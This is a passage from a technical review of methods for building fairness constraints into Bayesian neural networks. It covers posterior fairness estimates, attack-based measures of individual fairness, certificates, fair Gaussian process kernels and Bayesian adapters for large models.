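Panero and colleagues attribute the excess to Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Suppose a weight on a protected attribute has posterior mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The squared weight is 0.04 at the posterior mean but averages 0.05 over the posterior.

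The inequality explains why the average is too high, but not why more than half of the draws are. With one protected attribute, about half of the draws fall on each side of 0.2. With a second attribute whose weight has mean 0 and the same standard deviation, the sum of squares exceeds 0.04 in 60% of draws, because any nonzero value of the second weight increases the sum. More protected attributes should therefore make the problem worse.

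In a linear regression, the averaged prediction is the same as the prediction from the posterior mean of the weights. The deployed average can therefore meet the budget even when most networks in the posterior exceed it. Picking a single draw for its accuracy would probably give a less fair result, since Panero and colleagues found that the less fair draws were more accurate.

They recommend setting the target below the legal or policy threshold, by a margin that depends on the data. This margin can be large. For the single weight above to stay between −0.2 and 0.2 with 95% probability, its mean would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.02 if its standard deviation stayed the same.

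On real data from 20,800 law students, the intervals for the weights were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring budgets. For the 5,855 defendants in the COMPAS data, however, the intervals at budgets of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped. The posterior describes only how fair this model is given this sample. A regulator might also ask how often the whole procedure yields a compliant model, which can be estimated by resampling the data.

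A posterior for a fairness measure can also mislead in the other direction. In *B-Fair*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) audited car-insurance premiums in Chicago. Their measure rises when an area pays more than another with similar accident risk but a smaller minority share. The point estimate was 0.0037, just below a threshold of 0.00372 obtained by permuting the data. All 500 posterior draws were above the threshold, with a mean of 0.004, and they treat this as decisive evidence of unfairness.

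But the measure depends on absolute differences in estimated minority shares between areas, which noise in the estimates tends to enlarge. The threshold is a fair comparison only if the permuted data include the same noise. Otherwise the noise alone could push the draws above the threshold.

### Individual fairness without a fairness prior

Doherty and colleagues asked in 2023 whether BNNs are fairer to individuals than ordinary networks even when the prior doesn't encode fairness. They measured δ, the largest difference in the averaged prediction between any two similar people. Searching all pairs is infeasible, so they adapted adversarial attacks, which look for small changes to an input that greatly affect the output.

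The simpler attack takes a person x and moves every feature by one step:

x* = x + η · sign( E[∇ₓ loss(f_w(x), y)] )

The expectation is over networks drawn from the posterior, and η contains a step size for each feature, set by the similarity metric. The attack can therefore move further along features with less weight in the metric. If the result is no longer similar to x, a line search brings it back within range. The stronger attack repeats smaller steps.

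Doherty and colleagues then attack a random sample of people and report the largest change they find as δ. Their sampling bound shows that 738 people are enough to estimate the share who satisfy the condition to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Even a perfect attack would therefore not rule out that 5% of people exceed δ. A real attack can also miss a person's worst change, so the reported δ may be too low.

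The experiments used the Adult and Folktables data, with gender as the protected feature, and varied the depth and width of the networks. In the vast majority of cases, BNNs trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had much lower δ than ordinary networks. Variational inference usually lowered δ too, but not on Adult with the stronger attack and a Mahalanobis metric. Wider networks were less fair, while deeper ones were more often fairer.

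To look for the cause, they attacked 100 test points using averages of between 1 and 50 networks from the posterior, and repeated the draws 15 times. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, averaging 50 networks instead of 1 cut the measured bias by 50%. Averaging had almost no effect on an ensemble of ordinary networks. But even a single network drawn from a Bayesian neural network was significantly fairer than the ensemble.

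Doherty and colleagues suggest that Bayesian training and averaging both reduce the size of the gradients. The cancellation described above is consistent with the effect of averaging. A feature's effect can have opposite signs in different networks from an accurate posterior, whereas it probably had the same sign across the members of the ensemble.

Cancellation cannot explain why a single draw is fairer, but the Gaussian prior might, because it pulls all weights towards zero and so makes the network less sensitive to every feature. If so, an ordinary network with matching weight decay should get much of the same benefit. A BNN could also score well by giving everyone a similar probability, so δ is hard to interpret without each network's accuracy. The finding is encouraging for small networks on census data, but it concerns sensitivity to small changes, not parity.

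### Proofs for single networks

An attack that finds a violation proves that a network is unfair, but the network may still be unfair if the attack finds none. *FairProof* (2024) therefore describes the BNN result as an estimate. Its own method lets a model's owner issue fairness certificates, which are proofs that no violation exists within a stated set of inputs.

In 2022, Benussi and colleagues obtained certificates for ordinary networks that cover all pairs of similar people. They put piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on each activation function, which turns the search for the worst pair into a mixed-integer linear programme, for which standard solvers exist. The solver can stop at any time and still return a valid upper bound on δ. The main tests used networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units and a three-minute time limit, and further tests included networks with thousands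 of neurons.

Removing the protected features from the input still left the bound above 0.5 for every model at a similarity threshold of 0.25, so the method could not rule out that two similar people would receive opposite decisions. Training with the certificate in the loss took about three hours on average and, for networks with more than one hidden layer, lowered the bound by an average factor of 78,598 compared with removing the features.

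Such small bounds deserve some suspicion, because a network certified to meet them must give nearly everyone the same probability. If δ is 0.0001 and a chain of 100 steps connects two very different people, with each step joining similar people, their probabilities differ by at most 0.01. A threshold can still separate people whose probabilities barely differ.

Khedr and Shoukry's verifier, *CertiFair* (2022), checks whether all similar pairs receive the same class. *FairQuant* (2024) reports the percentage of inputs that it can prove fair or show to be unfair, which is more informative when a network fails the all-or-nothing test. Failure is common, and *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that the verifier Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 widely used classifiers and reached no verdict on the other 6.

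Larger networks require a weaker claim or a looser bound. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, note that a guarantee for all inputs has to cover implausible inputs such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. They instead bound the average violation in every population within a chosen distance of the observed one.

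The method passes a range of inputs through the network and computes a range for each unit, which takes about as long as two ordinary predictions. The ranges can be too wide because the method does not account for how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method computes a range from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate, so the certificates became looser as networks grew.

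Training single-layer networks of up to 4,096 neurons took under an hour. The table gives results for smaller networks, with two layers of 256 neurons, on three Folktables tasks. Each cell shows accuracy, then the certified bound on the average violation.

| Training | Income | Employment | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected feature removed | 82.0%, 1.000 | 80.9%, 0.999 | 72.1%, 1.000 |
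| Penalty on violations near training examples | 77.1%, 0.130 | 74.3%, 0.178 | 69.9%, 0.288 |
| Penalty on the bound for nearby populations | 72.5%, 0.042 | 72.4%, 0.067 | 68.1%, 0.071 |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 gives no information about whether a network is fair. The strictest training produced useful certificates but lowered accuracy by 4 to 9.5 percentage points.

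Zhang and Sun report a much larger network, with about 8.4 million parameters. They start from a network proved fair with Fairify and randomly replace the protected feature during training, which should cancel its influence on the updates. Their central theorem is that an updated network is "expected to be individually fair", which is weaker than a proof that the network from a particular run is fair.

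This definition is also less demanding than the others, because it compares people who differ only in the protected feature. Deleting that feature from the input satisfies the definition exactly for a network of any size and requires no theorem. The network size certified under this definition is therefore no evidence that certificates for broader notions of similarity can scale as far.

### Proofs for a distribution over weights

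None of these certificates covers a posterior. The nearest methods for BNNs concern adversarial robustness, where the output must stay within a safe set S for every input in a small region T. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that correspond to claims in this section. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe throughout T. Decision robustness means that the averaged model's decision is safe throughout T.

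The method divides weight space into boxes. For each box, it computes the range of outputs that networks in the box could give for inputs in T. If the whole range is safe, it adds the box's posterior probability to a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. To bound decision robustness, it averages the boxes' extreme outputs, weighted by the boxes' probabilities. These bounds are guaranteed only for the approximate posterior that inference produced, which may differ from the true one.

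The proof gets harder as the number of weights grows. With independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean contains 95% of the probability for one weight but only 1% for 100 weights. To contain 95% for 5,000 weights, it has to extend about 4.4 standard deviations in every direction, and the proof must hold for every combination of weights in the box. Wicker and colleagues still obtained useful bounds for a network with 471,000 parameters that distinguished two kinds of traffic sign, but the network had undergone adversarial training and the permitted changes to the image were tiny. *BNN-DP* (2023) bounds the averaged decision one layer at a time.

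Wicker and colleagues note that individual fairness fits their formulation, but they test only robustness. The extension looks feasible for one person. Let T be the set of everyone similar to that person. If a lower and an upper bound on the averaged predictions over T differ by at most δ, the averaged model treats the person fairly under the definition. A guarantee for everybody is harder because both members of each similar pair can then vary over the whole input space. A limited search found no published certificate of either kind for a BNN.

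Group fairness has a statistical guarantee that does apply to distributions over weights. In its simplest form, which Bastian and colleagues generalise from earlier work by Oneto and colleagues, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − c over the choice of training sample,

true gap ≤ measured gap + √( (K + log(4√m₀/c)) / (2m₀) ) + √( (K + log(4√m₁/c)) / (2m₁) )

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. The bound applies to new people from the same population, whereas samplers that enforce constraints on training data do not guarantee that those constraints hold for new people.

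With 5,000 people in each group and c = 0.05, the two added terms come to 6 percentage points if K is 0, 15 if K is 50, and 45 if K is 500. A posterior over thousands of weights can easily have a K in the hundreds, so this version would often be too weak to be useful for a BNN. Bastian and colleagues derive a tighter version but test it only on votes among one-feature rules, not on neural networks.

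The gap in this bound is also a signed average over classifiers, so opposite gaps can cancel. The bound applies when a new classifier is drawn for each person. For ordinary error rates, the majority vote's error is at most twice the random classifier's, so a bound on the random classifier also gives one for the vote. No such rule exists for the difference between two groups' error rates. Bastian and colleagues therefore derive a separate bound for the vote, which also requires limits on how often the sampled classifiers err where the vote is right and where it is wrong. They can compute those limits for weighted votes, but an averaged neural network would need separate limits.

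## Which constraints current methods cannot express

When Sam and colleagues introduced their learned prior, they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no other BNN method could incorporate general forms of domain knowledge into a prior. They named feature importance and fairness as examples that existing methods handle badly. They also argued that such requirements are hard to encode in a Gaussian process kernel because they depend on the input data.

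The 2019 penalty prior of Du and colleagues is a counterexample. It discourages sensitivity to a race classifier's output, which puts a feature-importance requirement and a fairness requirement into one BNN prior. Any other non-negative measure could replace their penalty. Sam and colleagues do not cite this work.

### Writing parity into a kernel

At least three groups had also put fairness into a Gaussian process by the end of 2019. The simplest construction is by Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Fair Regression*. Let g be the difference between two groups' average outputs. Under a Gaussian process, g is a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities, so it is Gaussian too. One can then treat "g = 0" as a noiseless observation and condition on it, which changes the kernel to

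k_fair(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − c(x) c(x′) / v

where c(x) is the covariance between f(x) and g, and v is the variance of g. In the two-weight hiring model, the original kernel is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, c(x) is 0.5x₁ + x₂, and v is 1.25. The formula then gives

k_fair(x, x′) = 0.8 (x₁ − 0.5x₂)(x₁′ − 0.5x₂′)

Every function drawn from this prior is a multiple of x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is skill relative to the group's average, so every draw gives the groups equal average scores. *Intersectionality* (2018) handles several groups by adding one row and one column to the kernel matrix for each additional condition.

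A softer version comes from Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*. They penalise the statistical dependence between the outputs and the protected feature, and show that the penalty amounts to a new Gaussian process prior. At the training inputs, the covariance matrix changes from K to

(K⁻¹ + δHLH)⁻¹

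where L records how similar people are in the protected feature, H subtracts averages, and δ sets the strength. With two groups and the simplest choice of L, the added term is proportional to g², so this is the parity penalty from the hiring model in kernel form. The kernel contains the training inputs and group labels, which shows that dependence on the input data is no obstacle.

Tan, Fredrikson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, present what they believe is the first fair Gaussian process prior, although Fitzsimons and colleagues had conditioned one on equal group averages eight months before. The construction has four steps:

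1. Find the combinations B of the features that contain all the information about the protected attribute S.
2. Keep only combinations C that are uncorrelated with those, which means BᵀVar(X)C = 0.
3. Do the same with functions instead of features. Each training example contributes one function κ(·, xⱼ), and the fair functions are weighted sums of these.
4. Choose d functions that lie between the fair ones and those that best predict the label, with a number ε that sets the compromise, and put a Gaussian prior on their coefficients.

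If the applicants in the hiring model are split evenly between the two groups, the second step gives x₁ − 0.5x₂ again. At ε = 1, every function drawn from the prior is fair, so the prior restricts individual functions, not just their average.

Tan and colleagues prove that the fair features have zero covariance with S, but they obtain full independence by assuming that the features and S are jointly Gaussian. A yes-or-no attribute cannot be Gaussian. For such an attribute, zero covariance means only that the features have the same average in both groups, which does not ensure demographic parity.

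The last step also uses the training labels to choose the d functions, and the likelihood uses the same labels again. The paper's bound implies that a yes-or-no label needs at most one function. Every draw from the prior is then a multiple of a single function that the labels helped to select, so the posterior can represent very little uncertainty.

Even so, the method was generally more accurate than its competitors at a given level of fairness on two real datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Gender was the protected attribute, and fairness was measured by the correlation between predictions and gender. A competing method based on adversarial training came closer to equalised odds on COMPAS but was less accurate.

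The strong form of the claim by Sam and colleagues is wrong, because earlier researchers had already put both sensitivity and fairness into priors, and fairness into kernels. Their new contribution is a general method for turning any differentiable loss into a reusable Gaussian over a network's weights, with correlations between the weights. The fair Gaussian processes do not provide this, and they enforce equal average scores rather than equal acceptance rates. Conditioning keeps a Gaussian process Gaussian only if the condition is linear in the function, and an acceptance rate is not linear because it depends on which scores cross a threshold.

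### From a Gaussian process to a network

Linear conditions on a Gaussian process can express many constraints. Smoothness and periodicity each take one line to specify. Leaving a feature out of the kernel makes the function ignore it, and averaging the kernel over x and −x for each input makes the function return the same value for both. Requiring zero slope at a given pixel of a given image is also a linear condition, so one can condition on a separate mask for every image. These constraints are useful for BNNs only if the Gaussian process's prior can be transferred to a network.

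Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the KL divergence between distributions over functions is infinite for almost any BNN and any Gaussian process that isn't limited to finitely many basis functions. This is an obstacle to the obvious approach, variational inference with that divergence. For example, as the weights of a ten-weight network vary, its outputs at eleven inputs trace out a surface of at most ten dimensions in an eleven-dimensional space. The network puts all its probability on that surface, while the Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole space and gives the surface a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite.

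Two Gaussians in a plane show how this happens. The first has standard deviation 1 in both directions, and the second has standard deviation 1 in one direction and s in the other. The divergence of the second from the first is ½(s² − 1 − log s²), which is 1.8 for s = 0.1, 6.4 for s = 0.001, and infinite for s = 0, when the second Gaussian lies entirely on a line.

Burt and colleagues proved the same for two single-layer ReLU networks of different widths. Moving a learned prior to a wider network therefore requires another measure of closeness, such as the maximum mean discrepancy that Sam and colleagues used. Burt and colleagues also caution that a network can still approximate a Gaussian process well, even though the KL divergence cannot measure how well.

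An earlier method by Sun, Zhang, Shi and Grosse avoided the infinity by averaging the divergence over random finite sets of inputs. Burt and colleagues tested this method on linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. All the approximations overfitted to some extent, because the average is smaller than the true divergence, which is the largest value over all sets of inputs.

Two later papers keep the divergence finite in different ways. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) generates both prior and posterior from the same architecture. This requires choosing a prior on that architecture's weights, which was the original difficulty. *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) adds a constant γ to the variance in every direction before comparing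 the distributions. In the plane example, a Gaussian that has collapsed onto a line gets a divergence of 1.8 for γ = 0.01 and 6.4 for γ = 10⁻⁶. Because the divergence depends on γ, the strength of the prior is partly the user's choice.

*FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) avoids the divergence. It trains one network with a penalty for departing from the Gaussian process prior, then fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. The penalty compares the network with the prior at a finite set of "context points", so it controls behaviour elsewhere only indirectly. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) tunes the network's activation functions together with its weight prior until the network behaves like the chosen process.

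The kernel-based weight prior of Alberts and Bilionis needs no divergence either, and the computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of weights. They test it on Brownian motion, noisy regression, periodic series and a physical inverse problem, but the effect of a fair kernel can be derived. The prior's density is exp(−½⟨f, S⁻¹f⟩), and the kernel of Li and colleagues adds a multiple of g² to the S⁻¹ term, so the new weight prior is the old one multiplied by exp(−λg²), which is a penalty prior. For a BNN, writing parity into the kernel is therefore a less direct way to express what a penalty already expresses.

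### Requirements that need missing information

A method can fall short of enforcing a constraint in three ways. It may be unable to express the constraint. It may express the constraint but be unable to compute it, because some input is missing or the approximation is too crude. Or it may compute the constraint without guaranteeing that the resulting network satisfies it.

Equalised odds cannot be written as a loss on unlabelled data. Suppose a network accepts one of two applicants from each group. If both accepted applicants are qualified and both rejected ones are not, the network satisfies equalised odds. If the labels in one group are swapped, the true-positive rate is 0 in that group and 1 in the other. The inputs and predictions are the same in both cases, so any loss computed from them alone is also the same.

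Substituting the network's own probabilities for the missing labels makes the check circular. If the network wrongly gave qualified members of a group low probabilities, the check would count few of them as qualified and so detect few mistakes. A better option is to build the prior from some of the labelled examples and leave those examples out of the likelihood. The estimates are then imprecise for rare groups. With only 20 qualified people in a group, an estimated true-positive rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

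Tan and colleagues' method handles equalised odds by removing information about the protected attribute separately among positive and negative examples. It cannot handle calibration or equal accuracy, because the set of functions it counts as fair always includes constant functions, which generally violate both. For example, if the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%, a model that rejects everyone is right for 50% of one group and 80% of the other.

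Counterfactual fairness is easy to write once someone supplies a causal model: φ is the squared difference between a person's score and the score of their counterfactual version. Without an agreed model there is nothing to compute. In the hiring model, that difference is w₂ if group membership has no effect on skill, and g = 0.5w₁ + w₂ if it does. A natural Bayesian response is to give each causal model a probability of one half and average the two penalties:

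exp(−12(½w₂² + ½g²))

Under this prior, the typical violation is about 0.25 whichever causal model is right, compared with 0.20 for someone who picks the right model and applies the full penalty. The prior has a larger effect on the weight on skill, whose standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.63, whereas either penalty alone leaves it at 0.90 or above. Averaging therefore makes the applicants' skill count for less without resolving the disagreement between the causal models.

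Other methods have a default answer to the causal question. The prior of Du and colleagues penalises only the direct effect w₂ when the guiding function is the group itself. Panero and colleagues treat every path from a protected feature to the prediction as inadmissible and leave uncertainty about causal models to future work.

The constraint "ignore the background" has a similar problem when nobody has marked the background. On DecoyMNIST, Sam and colleagues identified the background pixels from the uncorrupted images, which would not be available in a real application. For other tasks they suggest a segmentation network, but even a very accurate mask can fail. The grey patch covers 16 of an image's 784 pixels, so a mask that is correct on about 98% of the pixels can miss the whole patch, and the penalty then does not discourage the model from using the patch as a shortcut.

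A mask would not help with a shortcut that also covers the object, such as the colour cast in the tests by Dembinsky and colleagues. A guiding function could describe this shortcut, because an image's average colour can be computed with a simple formula. Group labels such as "waterbird on land" are another substitute, and they require one label per image instead of a pixel mask. Each alternative still requires a person to supply some other knowledge in place of the mask.

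### Either of two features, but not both

Suppose a hospital wants a model that uses either blood test A or blood test B, chosen based on the data, so that each patient needs only one test. In a linear model, the settings of the weights (w_A, w_B) that follow this rule and predict well are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A penalty prior can express the rule through a loss such as w_A²w_B².

A single Gaussian over these weights cannot represent the user's "A or B". The Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the two settings is centred at (0.5, 0.5), and in 38% of its draws both weights exceed 0.25. Variational inference tends instead to fit only one setting, such as (1, 0), which represents "A" alone. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the density at (0, 1) is then exp(−100) times the density at (1, 0). If B fits each labelled example better by 0.01 in log-likelihood, it takes 10,000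 examples to make up the difference.

Sam and colleagues' mixture of Gaussians is a partial answer, since each component could cover one setting, but nothing makes the components cover different settings. If each of five components is equally likely to cover either setting, all five cover the same one about 6% of the time.

Gaussian processes fail for a more basic reason. If a Gaussian process can produce functions close to "A only" and "B only", it can also produce functions close to their average, whichever kernel is used.

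Neural networks can escape this because their functions are not linear in the weights. For example, a network could contain a switch σ(100s), where σ is the sigmoid and s is one weight, that passes on A when the switch is near 1 and B when it is near 0. If s has a standard Gaussian prior, the switch lies between 0.05 and 0.95 in only 2.3% of draws, so one Gaussian represents "A or B" quite well. The difficulty therefore depends on both the Gaussian and the architecture, and a network built with the rule in mind could avoid it.

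Averaging the networks' predictions leaves a problem that no prior can solve. If half of the networks use test A and half use test B, the averaged prediction uses both, so every patient needs both tests. To avoid this, the hospital would have to draw one network and use it for every patient, which gives up the benefit of averaging.

### Every input, every population, every rule

Most of these priors and posterior constraints check a requirement only at sampled inputs, so they cannot rule out violations elsewhere. The usual sampling bounds do not apply to the inputs used to train the prior, because training adjusted the networks to comply at those inputs. A kernel that omits a feature is one of the few cases where the requirement holds everywhere by construction.

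For group fairness, a corresponding guarantee that holds for every population is nearly worthless. *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (2022) notes that strict parity forces a constant function if the distribution of inputs and groups is unknown. If a model gives two people different scores, it violates parity in a population where everyone in group 0 has the same inputs as the first person and everyone in group 1 has the same inputs as the second. The paper instead requires the violation to shrink to zero as the sample grows.

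A bound for one particular population is more realistic. The bounds of Bastian and colleagues are tighter when the posterior stays close to the prior, so a prior that favours fair networks might tighten them. Their experiments used uninformative priors, so they did not test this.

When two fairness rules conflict, a penalty prior still gives a compromise, and the output does not show that the rules were incompatible. Posterior constraints can reveal a conflict when no distribution satisfies the limits, because their multipliers then keep growing. This does not happen with demographic parity and equalised odds, because a network that ignores its input satisfies both, and a sampler can move towards such networks. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a tolerance of 5 percentage points on parity and exact equalised odds leave the true-positive rate at most 17 points above the false-positive rate.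 Calibration and equal error rates cannot both be satisfied in this way, since a constant score is not calibrated in both groups. The multipliers would then grow without settling, which would at least alert the user to the conflict.

### Constraints against methods

The table shows how the three kinds of failure apply to five families of methods. "Met in sample" means the method can enforce the requirement closely on the training data but not for new people.

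| Requirement | Output rules | Guiding functions | Learned Gaussian prior | Fair kernels | Posterior constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a listed feature | Cannot write | Cannot guarantee | Cannot guarantee | Met everywhere | Cannot guarantee |
| Equal average scores | Cannot write | Cannot write | Cannot guarantee | Met in sample | Met in sample |
| Equal rates of decisions | Cannot write | Cannot write | Cannot guarantee | Cannot write | Cannot guarantee |
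| Equalised odds | Cannot write | Cannot write | Cannot write without labels | Cannot guarantee | Met in sample |
| Counterfactual fairness, no agreed causal model | Cannot write | Cannot compute | Cannot compute | Cannot compute | Cannot compute |
| Ignore the background, no mask | Cannot write | Cannot compute without a formula for it | Cannot compute | Cannot compute | Cannot compute |
| Use A or B but not both | Cannot write | Cannot write | Cannot compute with one Gaussian | Cannot write | Cannot guarantee after averaging |
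| A rule at every input | Cannot guarantee | Cannot guarantee | Cannot guarantee | Met for simple invariances | Cannot guarantee |
| Two conflicting fairness rules | Cannot write | Cannot write | Cannot guarantee | Met only by useless models | Met only by useless models, or no solution |

The entries for posterior constraints assume that the sampler works. For equalised odds, for example, the evidence for this is the small credit-scoring test by Jeon and colleagues.

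### Larger models

All of the learned-prior experiments by Sam and colleagues used two-layer networks with 8 to 96 hidden units. The 96-unit network has only about 1,000 weights, fewer than the 6,400 in the 8-unit digit classifier, because it takes just eight clinical measurements as input. A rank-20 prior for a model with 7 billion weights would need 140 billion numbers for its shared directions alone. For large models, the practical option is to keep most of the weights fixed and use Bayesian inference only for the rest.

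The last layer is the easiest place to start. With the earlier layers frozen, the score is f(x) = wᵀh(x), where h(x) is the vector of features that those layers compute. Let d be the difference between two groups' average features. The gap in average scores is dᵀw, which is linear in w, so the construction of Fitzsimons and colleagues applies exactly. A standard Gaussian prior conditioned on a gap of zero has covariance

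I − ddᵀ/‖d‖²

The input gradients of the score are linear in w too, so a penalty on their squares also gives an exact Gaussian prior. This requires no variational approximation and avoids the infinite divergences, because the prior and posterior share the same finite set of features.

The drawback is that the last layer cannot separate inputs that earlier layers have mixed together. With 512 features, it has 512 free weights. Requiring a zero gradient at 16 background pixels in each of 100 images imposes up to 1,600 conditions on those weights, which can be enough to force them all to zero. The closest existing work is the group-aware prior of Rudner and colleagues, which they applied to the last layer of large pretrained networks. They estimated a single best setting of the weights rather than a posterior.

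Low-rank adapters reach further into the model. An adapter keeps a large weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal language models, describes the Bayesian version, which puts a distribution over A, B or both and averages predictions over draws from it. A rank-20 learned prior for one such adapter would need about 1.3 million numbers, which is practical.

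The usual prior here, a Gaussian centred on zero change, is a poor fit for fairness because it favours staying close to the pretrained model, including any bias or shortcut that model has already learned. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which adapts large models of forces between atoms, likewise centres its prior on the pretrained weights. It describes the use of BNN priors to bring in existing knowledge as "very underutilized".

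One search for Bayesian adapters and one for Bayesian last layers found no work from 2025 or 2026 that adds fairness or feature-importance constraints to either, though two searches are weak evidence that none exists. The work they did find has other aims. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports accuracy on question-answering tasks, including subjects unlike the training data. It was more accurate than an ordinary adapter on the task it trained on (81.6% versus 77.7%) and on health questions (50.6% versus 48.3%), but less accurate on engineering questions (37.5% versus 41.2%), so being Bayesian did not by itself make the model reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

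Existing work on fairness in large models appears to be non-Bayesian. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) concerns fair adapters when demographic data are private, and cites FairLoRA, a 2024 method for vision models. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds the constraint into the network as a layer that solves a small optimisation problem. In a wage-prediction test, penalties with λ below 100 failed to satisfy the constraints. A penalty with λ = 100 satisfied them, but with 11.2% higher error than the layer. Correcting the predictions afterwards was almost as accurate as the layer, but it lowered the predicted wages of 319 of 1,200 people by up to 5%.

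The layer also ran on five image architectures, including transformers, so the constraint itself can be used in large networks. In a Bayesian adapter, such a layer could apply the constraint to every sampled network, but it would have to solve the optimisation problem again for each sample.
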